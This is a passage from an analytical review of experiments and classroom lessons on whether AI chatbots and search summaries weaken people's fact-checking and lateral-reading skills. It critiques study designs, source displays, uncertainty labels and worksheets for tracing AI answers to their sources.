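The Self-search group did far better than the others on new claims, scoring 77.1% against 61.4% for Random News. If practice without AI caused that 15.7-point difference, people who use AI instead are missing a chance to learn. Churina and colleagues call unaided practice a stronger candidate for lasting improvement than either kind of AI help they tested, but there are several reasons to be careful.

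The researchers randomly assigned people to the other three conditions, but they recruited the Self-search group later and separately. The Self-search group may therefore have been better judges from the start. Comparing the groups on things that AI help couldn't have affected would be one way to check. The other groups took a short test of cognitive reflection, which measures whether people stop to question an answer that comes to mind too easily, and said how familiar they were with fact-checking tools and topics like these. The Self-search group did neither, so the comparison isn't possible.

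Fewer of them also came back. Only 147 of the 321 people in the Self-search group returned, or 45.8%, compared with 67% to 75% in the other groups. If the weaker judges stayed away, the average for those who returned would be too high. Suppose that the people who left would have scored 61.4%, the same as the Random News group. The average for the whole Self-search group would then have been

0.458 × 77.1% + 0.542 × 61.4% ≈ 68.6%.

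That would cut the advantage over Random News from 15.7 points to 7.2. This assumption is fairly harsh, because the people who left had not done much worse in the first session. They scored 71.0%, while those who later returned scored 75.8%, a gap that could be chance. If that 4.8-point gap had continued, the whole group would have averaged about 74.5%. For the advantage over Random News to disappear, the people who left would have had to score about 48%.

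The people who returned were slightly better educated and had higher incomes, but were similar in age, sex and politics. Churina and colleagues also removed the Self-search group's best scores to make up for its lower return rate. Its average stayed above those of the other groups, at 63% to 67%, but the differences were no longer statistically significant. Dropout probably explains part, but not all, of the Self-search group's advantage.

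A more serious problem is that the Self-search group doesn't seem to have improved. The scores of those who returned barely changed, from 75.8% in the first session to 77.1% in the second. The whole group led Random News by 14.3 points in the first session and 15.7 in the second. If practice had built a skill, the gap should have grown noticeably. One would expect a steady gap if the group had contained better judges all along.

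We would also expect this result if people had looked things up in both sessions. Churina and colleagues concede that the Self-search group worked under the same conditions both times, whereas the other two groups practised with Althea and then worked without it. Anyone who searched again in the second session could have found a fact check, since professional fact checkers had already covered nearly all the claims. The score would then partly measure the benefit of searching.

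This group may not have been "unaided" either. They were told, "Use any websites, tools, or strategies you would normally use". For many Americans that now includes ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews, and the researchers didn't record which sites or tools people used. So the study may have compared people who had to use one particular AI system with people who could use whatever they liked, including other AI systems.

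### A chatbot that asks questions

The newest of the three experiments is larger and randomly assigned people to all of its groups. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) tested people in the United States, India and Singapore, with about 2,200 in the main analysis. Several of the researchers also worked on Althea.

The false claims in this experiment paired a real photograph with a false caption. One picture showed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, meeting the president of Singapore, but the caption said the visitor was the prime minister of New Zealand. The photographs are unaltered, so looking for visual flaws such as strange hands won't help. The best way to catch the error is to find out where the photograph came from, so this experiment is a better test of the skills that matter for source comparison.

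One group received no correction, a second received links to sources, and a third received a written explanation. The fourth talked to a chatbot that took them through five steps, including checking whether the picture matched the caption and where the claim came from. The chatbot asked a question at each step and gave its verdict only at the end. A week later, participants judged claims again without this help.

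Right after the corrections, chatbot users told true claims from false ones slightly better than the uncorrected group did, by about 0.07 points on a five-point scale. Links and written explanations did not detectably change accuracy, but all three corrections made people a little less willing to share false claims. Over the following week, the chatbot group's accuracy fell by 0.10 points more than the uncorrected group's, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.09). The link and explanation groups' accuracy changed by about as much as the uncorrected group's.

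Most of this decline appears to be the chatbot's immediate benefit wearing off. The chatbot group started the week 0.07 points ahead of people who had received no correction, so after falling back by 0.10 it would have been only about 0.03 points behind them. This calculation is rough because the two figures come from different analyses. Jaidka and colleagues instead interpret the fall as a real decline that the chatbot caused, and say that it points in the same direction as the MIT result.

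The results for separate countries are harder to interpret. In India, chatbot users' unaided judgement clearly declined when their starting point was measured one way. In Singapore, it declined only on claims people had already seen. In the United States, chatbot users did better on one of the later tests, though that result could be chance. When researchers try several measures in several countries, a few striking results are likely to appear even if there is no real effect. Jaidka and colleagues argue that the Indian result is trustworthy because the test had high statistical power, meaning a good chance of detecting a real effect. But they calculated the power from the effect they had observed, and any strongly significant result will look well powered by that method.

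India still provides the most worrying evidence of the three countries, because the fall there was about as large on claims the chatbot had never discussed as on those it had. If another experiment gets the same result, it would suggest a single conversation can make people slightly worse at judging claims it didn't cover.

The three-country experiment also bears on Danry's distinction between chatbots that tell people things and those that ask them questions. In the MIT study, people whose chatbot asked more guiding questions judged fakes more accurately afterwards, but the researchers had examined many conversational habits and this link was barely statistically significant. Being asked how confident they were was associated with doing worse. In the three-country experiment, people randomly assigned to a chatbot that asked questions had no advantage a week later. They had only one short,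 scripted conversation, so a longer course of questioning might still work.

### People with more to lose

Most participants in these experiments probably had little skill in checking claims, so their performance couldn't decline much. The colonoscopy study followed clearly skilled doctors, but *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists published objections to reading its result as skill loss. The study covered only 19 doctors and didn't report how long they spent looking. The number of growths found per examination didn't fall significantly, nor did detection of the more dangerous ones, which is hard to explain if the doctors had become worse at recognising growths. An earlier randomised trial had also found that this kind of AI didn't help doctors detect more growths. If the tool wasn't helping, it is less clear why they would have come to depend on it.

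*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) followed AI users over three rounds of questions. The share who treated AI as normal for regular work rose from 19.0% to 65.2%, and the paper describes an erosion of people's ability to verify answers. Its evidence for erosion is how confident people felt about solving problems and checking the AI's work, which is a poor substitute for testing them. People may lose confidence because they have discovered how often AI is wrong, which would make them better checkers. The MIT study found a mismatch in the other direction, in that about a quarter of its participants came to believe the chatbot was teaching them to spot fakes, while the group as a whole got worse at it over a month.

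### A verdict without a second tab

The final tests in the MIT and Althea studies measured whether people reached the right verdict once they no longer had the AI tool. Neither study recorded whether they opened a second page, chose a better source or noticed that two sources disagreed. The studies therefore can't show whether AI help makes people better or worse at lateral reading.

This matters because much of the skill is in what people do before they reach a verdict. While developing Althea, Churina and colleagues watched a handful of people check claims on their own. Most typed keywords into Google, skimmed long articles and assumed that the sources were reliable. Many gave up within five minutes. If using AI made people give up after two minutes instead, a test that records only immediate verdicts would miss the change.

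Such a test could also miss existing skill. The fact checkers whom Wineburg and McGrew watched were good at their job because they left an unfamiliar page within seconds. If they had been given only a headline and a photograph and told to decide whether they were real, they would have had to rely on the close looking they normally avoid, and they might have scored no better than the students.

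## Whether design and teaching can keep people comparing sources

Google could change how its summaries display sources for everyone at once, whereas a teacher reaches one class at a time, so even a small benefit from a better display would matter. But most design experiments record only what people do while using the design, and people who check more because of a display may not learn anything they can use elsewhere.

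### Where to put the sources

He and Liu (2025), in *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, asked 394 Americans to write a short essay on a disputed policy, such as universal health care, using a chatbot that searched the web. They randomly assigned each person to one of five screens. One showed no sources. The other four gave each source's title, web domain and a short extract, but in different places:

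- in a list that stayed hidden until the reader pressed a button
- on a card that popped up when the pointer rested on a citation
- in a list below each answer
- in a sidebar, with each source level with the sentence it supported.

People hovered over the source cards about 25 times with the sidebar or the list below the answer, and four or five times with the other two designs. But with every design, they opened fewer than one source each on average.

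In the follow-up experiment, *Seeing to Think?*, He and Liu gave each of 372 people one of the four screens with sources and required them to cite at least four different sources in their essays. The table shows averages per person.

| | Hidden list | Pop-up card | List below | Sidebar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer moved over a source card | 5.5 times | 6.2 times | 26.0 times | 33.1 times |
| Opened a source | 4.5 times | 1.2 times | 2.2 times | 2.6 times |
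| Time spent reading opened sources | 69 s | 23 s | 41 s | 52 s |
| Citations in the essay | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

People opened the most sources on the screen that showed the least information about them. This may be because people with a hidden source list have to click a citation number to find out what it refers to, while a pop-up card shows this immediately. The card is somewhat useful because it names the publisher, but the only part of the source it shows is an extract that the system picked.

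People with pop-up cards opened about one source each but cited at least four, so on average they cited nearly three they had never opened. Laflen describes college assignments that require, for instance, four scholarly sources, two of them from library databases. A student with a chatbot could meet such a requirement without reading any of the sources.

A language model marked the essays for critical thinking. It gave people with the sidebar lower marks than people with the hidden list when the chatbot had cited few sources, and higher marks when the chatbot had cited many. The estimated crossover was roughly 18 citations over the whole conversation, below the average of about 26. This is encouraging for the sidebar, but people who asked more questions also saw more citations, so the pattern may partly reflect differences between participants. He and Liu also planted no errors in the answers,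 so the experiment can't show which screen helps readers catch one.

The sidebar may also have a drawback. In the first experiment, it was the only design that significantly increased people's agreement with the policy they were writing about, compared with the screen that showed no sources. If hardly anyone opens the sources, a column of respectable names beside an answer could make the answer more persuasive without leading people to check it more.

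### Marking what the AI is unsure about

A system could instead show readers which statements most need checking. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Four answers were right and four were wrong. Participants could open links in the answer or use a Google search panel before deciding.

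The first group saw plain answers. The second saw a bar showing the model's uncertainty about the whole answer. The third saw a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, with a percentage on each. The fourth saw the answer with doubtful words shaded red. The figures below are per 100 answers.

| Marking | Links opened, AI right | Links opened, AI wrong | Searches, AI right | Searches, AI wrong |
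|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 85 | 27 | 33 |
| Whole answer | 48 | 67 | 22 | 33 |
| Each argument | 20 | 37 | 15 | 32 |
| Each word | 38 | 61 | 35 | 37 |

Villavicencio and colleagues report that people checked wrong answers significantly more than right ones only when the marks covered the whole answer or each argument. The evidence for the whole-answer group is self-reported, with people saying they relied on a web search for 53% of wrong answers and 38% of right ones. The evidence for the group with marked arguments is the links and searches in the table.

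The experiment is weak evidence that marking uncertainty makes checking more selective, because people who saw no marks opened more than twice as many links for wrong answers as for right ones. That gap was the widest in the table in absolute terms, though it was not statistically significant, perhaps because a few people did much of the clicking. Some participants said that broken or irrelevant links had made them suspicious, so they had clues other than the marks.

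There is better evidence that the diagram reduced checking overall. People shown the diagram opened a link for about 32% of answers, compared with 56% for people shown plain answers, and they also searched less. One diagram user didn't verify anything, explaining that "I found the AI tool to summarize all key information". Looking over a diagram of arguments probably feels like checking, even though the model being checked produced every part of it.

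Shading individual words, by contrast, raised the share of answers people accepted from 67% to 73%. They accepted 58% of the wrong answers, compared with 47% in the group without marks. The shading may have made the unshaded words look more reliable than they were.

No form of marking made people more accurate. All four groups got between 62% and 66% of the questions right. One participant reported verifying the answers carefully and being very confident, but got half the questions right, the same as expected from guessing. The model's estimates of its own uncertainty were unreliable, and better estimates might help more.

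### What people think a label means

Confidence labels are simpler, but readers don't agree on what they mean. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight AI users for *When Should I Trust This?*. Some took "85% confident" to mean an 85% chance that the answer was right, and others thought it meant that 85% of the answer was accurate. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that".

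Warren and colleagues then showed each of 5,151 Americans a screenshot of one chatbot answer about caring for a snake plant, working out an acceleration or taking a blood pressure drug. Half the answers were wrong. The wrong medical answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg. Different versions had source icons, confidence labels, percentages or no indicator.

People rated right answers 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63 on a five-point scale of accuracy. Those who saw a confidence indicator rated answers marked high confidence 3.77 and answers marked low confidence 3.62. The labels therefore affected ratings about as much as the answers' actual accuracy did. Since the researchers assigned the labels without regard to accuracy, the labels misled people as often as they helped. The experiment measured only ratings and gave people no chance to check the answers.

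The same project included a survey of 1,000 Americans who used AI at least monthly. Of these, 947 said they verified AI answers some of the time, 39 said they never did and 14 said they always did. The most common methods were looking for more information online and reviewing the AI's sources. In records of actual behavior, though, people rarely click on the sources cited in Google's summaries. The survey answers and the records can both be true if "some of the time" means only rarely. On average, respondents neither agreed nor disagreed that fact-checking AI takes too much time.

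### Warnings and forced pauses

In *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026), 45 frequent chatbot users installed a browser extension that sent each answer they received to another AI model, usually from a different company. The second model looked for problems such as invented facts and unjustified confidence. The extension hid its findings in the first week and put a coloured label under each answer in the second.

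Nearly everyone said the labels made them more aware of possible harms, but their behaviour changed little. People asked for a source, checked a fact or challenged the chatbot 8.7% of the time after a hidden warning and 10.8% of the time after a visible one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Challenges and corrections became more common, while requests for sources fell from 5.0% to 3.1%.

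People also reported checking less on their own during the week with warnings, although most of that decline could be chance. Some felt comfortable trusting any answer the extension hadn't flagged. That was risky, since in an earlier test the model's judgments about whether a conversation contained a problem matched the researchers' only 75% of the time. After the study, 26 of the 45 people said they verified more than before it, but one admitted that without the labels, "I sometimes don't think to check." The study had no comparison group, and the extension did not record whether people checked more afterwards.

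A stronger design withholds the system's answer until users have committed to their own, which psychologists call cognitive forcing. According to the research that *AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews, this reduces automatic acceptance of AI advice more reliably than explanations do. But three versions failed to reduce bias in judgements about whether psychiatric patients would be violent, especially among people who don't much enjoy thinking hard. Results were mixed in a small study of *VArify* (2026), a food science tool that showed users the retrieved evidence before the answer. One user examined the evidence first, as intended, but another found the sequence confusing, and two sometimes missed the button that revealed the answer.

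*AI Watchdog* also cites five experiments in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than doing the task from scratch. If that applies to search, the best design would make checking quick, for example by putting the supporting passage next to each claim. Several of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed wanted this. But readers would still see only sources the system had chosen. None of these experiments tested a screen showing a page that the AI had not used or that contradicted its answer.

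### Is it enough to hold back the answer?

Some supporters of better design want AI systems to guide people to the evidence instead of answering them directly. The exploratory mode of Althea, a fact-checking assistant that Churina and colleagues built, offers a test of this idea. People who used this mode took about 5.5 checking steps per claim, compared with 2.6 for people who got a verdict straight away. Ten days later, however, the exploratory group judged new claims no better than people who had never used Althea.

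So a design can make people check more while they use it without producing a lasting gain in accuracy. The test is imperfect because people still received a verdict after reviewing the evidence, although Churina and colleagues sometimes describe the exploratory mode as giving none. A system that never gave a verdict might do better, as might one that people used for months. The question-asking chatbot that Jaidka and colleagues tested also gave a verdict in the end and left people with no lasting advantage.

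Althea may also have failed because it found, selected and summarised the evidence itself, so people got no practice in choosing search terms or picking a source from a page of results. One woman tried to find out who owned a trust connected with a claim, as a lateral reader would, but Althea directed her back to the original question. Another participant, who works in the media, said, "I want it to fetch the documents so I can read them".

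Leaving all the searching to the user can also fail. Bink and colleagues tested a coaching copilot that did this, and fewer than half of its users opened a search result.

### Lateral reading from an AI answer

Lateral reading usually begins by asking who is behind a page. For an AI summary, the answer is Google or OpenAI, which doesn't help students judge a claim about head injuries. Teachers have therefore added a first step in which students trace the summary back to its source pages.

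The most detailed version is lilyPD's worksheet *Lateral Reading with AI* (2026), from a website for teachers at William & Mary, a university in Virginia. Suppose the parent from the head-bump example filled it in.

1. She types her question into Google and copies the sentence about keeping the child awake into the first column.
2. She opens one of the pages the summary cites, looks for the passage the AI probably used, and copies it into the second column.
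3. She does the same with another cited page and fills in the third column.
4. She picks a search result that the summary did not cite and copies what it says about sleep into the fourth column.
5. She notes what all four columns have in common and where they differ, then answers the question in three or four sentences of her own.

In the real case she would have got stuck at the second step, because none of the cited pages contained the instruction. That would have been the most useful thing she learned. But the worksheet has no guidance for students who can't find the passage, so a student who wants to finish might copy the nearest paragraph about head injuries. A teacher could fix this by telling the class that an empty box counts as a finding.

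The worksheet also has no question about who published the pages. A student could complete it using a hospital's website or the website of a shop that sells cots. It teaches her to compare sources but omits the part of lateral reading she would use to decide which of two conflicting pages to believe.

Other lessons cover similar material in less detail. Mah's *How do I fact-check AI search results?* is a 60-minute lesson for CRAFT, Stanford's collection of classroom materials about AI. It applies lateral reading to AI answers and also addresses how to prompt AI for better information. In the Digital Inquiry Group's *AI Chatbot Claims*, students learn how chatbots produce information, then use lateral reading to investigate some of a chatbot's claims. Wineburg and Ziv write that the group is also experimenting with teaching students to ask a chatbot for its sources and to direct it away from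 Reddit threads and random blogs towards people with expertise.

### Why the fourth column matters most

A reader who checks only the pages an AI summary cites will miss any error the AI copied from them, unless another cited page contradicts it. Suppose 10 summaries in 100 are wrong, six because the AI repeated an error from a cited page and four because it misread a page or made something up. The reader can catch those four by opening every cited page, but an independent source gives her a chance of catching all ten.

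If the first three columns of the completed worksheet agree and the fourth doesn't, students shouldn't count the three as independent sources. The summary was supposed to draw on the two cited pages, so its agreement with them adds almost no evidence. Those pages may not be independent of each other either, because the same system chose both, possibly because they fitted its answer.

Even the fourth source comes from Google's ranking for the same question. A reader can get further from that ranking by searching for the particular claim in different words. Pilgrim (2026), in *SEARCHing Smarter in the Age of AI*, gives an example from a lesson on the Dust Bowl, the dust storms that struck the American plains in the 1930s. After reading the AI answer, a student might search, "Did the Dust Bowl strip the Great Plains of native grasses?" But a question like this is likely to bring up another AI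 summary, and the student may compare the two and think she has found a second source. Pilgrim mentions elsewhere that adding "-AI" to a search removes the summary, which would help here.

Pilgrim's method has six steps, and cross-referencing is the fifth. At the second, students look at the sources the summary links to, and Pilgrim says they can stop there if they have found what they need, partly to save energy. A busy class could follow these instructions without ever reaching an independent source. Pilgrim also asks students to consider whether an answer seems true, a test Wineburg and Ziv consider unreliable when the student doesn't know the subject.

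### Do the lessons work?

These lessons come without results from any trial. There is good reason to expect some benefit, since a few hours of ordinary lateral reading lessons made students far more likely to leave an unfamiliar website. But those students were looking at a page with an identifiable owner, and they may not think to do the same with a fluent answer from a chatbot they use every day.

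Two recent studies tested more general teaching about AI. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned some high school seniors to read a text about how ChatGPT works, what it gets wrong and how to use it properly. All the students then solved maths puzzles with ChatGPT's suggestions, half of which were wrong. They adopted 52.1% of the wrong suggestions, and reading the text made no detectable difference to how often they did so.

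*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) had a better result with a two-hour workshop for middle school students, which changed how they used a language model on a science task, at least in the short term. The workshop taught practical habits as well as facts about AI, which may explain why it did more than a text. However, the study seems to have measured how students managed the model, and a student can question a chatbot at length without opening another source.

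These results suggest that students need to practise dealing with AI mistakes, not just be told that AI makes them. That would also fit the survey and the browser-extension study, in which people already knew about AI errors but seldom acted on them. Researchers should therefore observe what students do in trials. *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) criticises the evidence for educators' AI training courses for relying largely on self-reports, interviews and knowledge tests, which reveal little about whether the training carries over into practice.

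### The cost of checking

Nobody is going to fill in a four-column worksheet for every search. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, people who saw Overviews made about 98 searches in two weeks, and about 42% of searches triggered a summary, which comes to 41 summaries. A professional fact checker can investigate a website in a little over two minutes. If an ordinary reader took three minutes to check each summary, she would spend

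41 × 3 = 123 minutes

over the two weeks, or nearly nine minutes a day. Much of it would go on film times and recipes. If she checked only one summary in ten, the total would fall to about 12 minutes, which many people could manage.

People also dislike the effort. Participants in the Althea study rated most sessions between 4.7 and 4.9 out of 5, but those who had to judge five unfamiliar claims without a tool rated theirs 3.5. Churina and colleagues point out that this group had the best scores on new claims, although its members may have been better judges to begin with. A company that required this much effort on its search page would probably lose users to a competitor that didn't. Elangovan and colleagues favour tools from independent developers partly for this reason, but such tools reach only people who care enough to install them.

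The objection is weaker in a classroom, where students already do much that they wouldn't choose to do. A teacher can also show them how to decide which one summary in ten to check. It makes more sense to choose by how much harm a wrong answer would do than by how doubtful the answer sounds, which is a poor guide. A parent in a hurry could ring a doctor, who is also an independent source, instead of comparing browser tabs.
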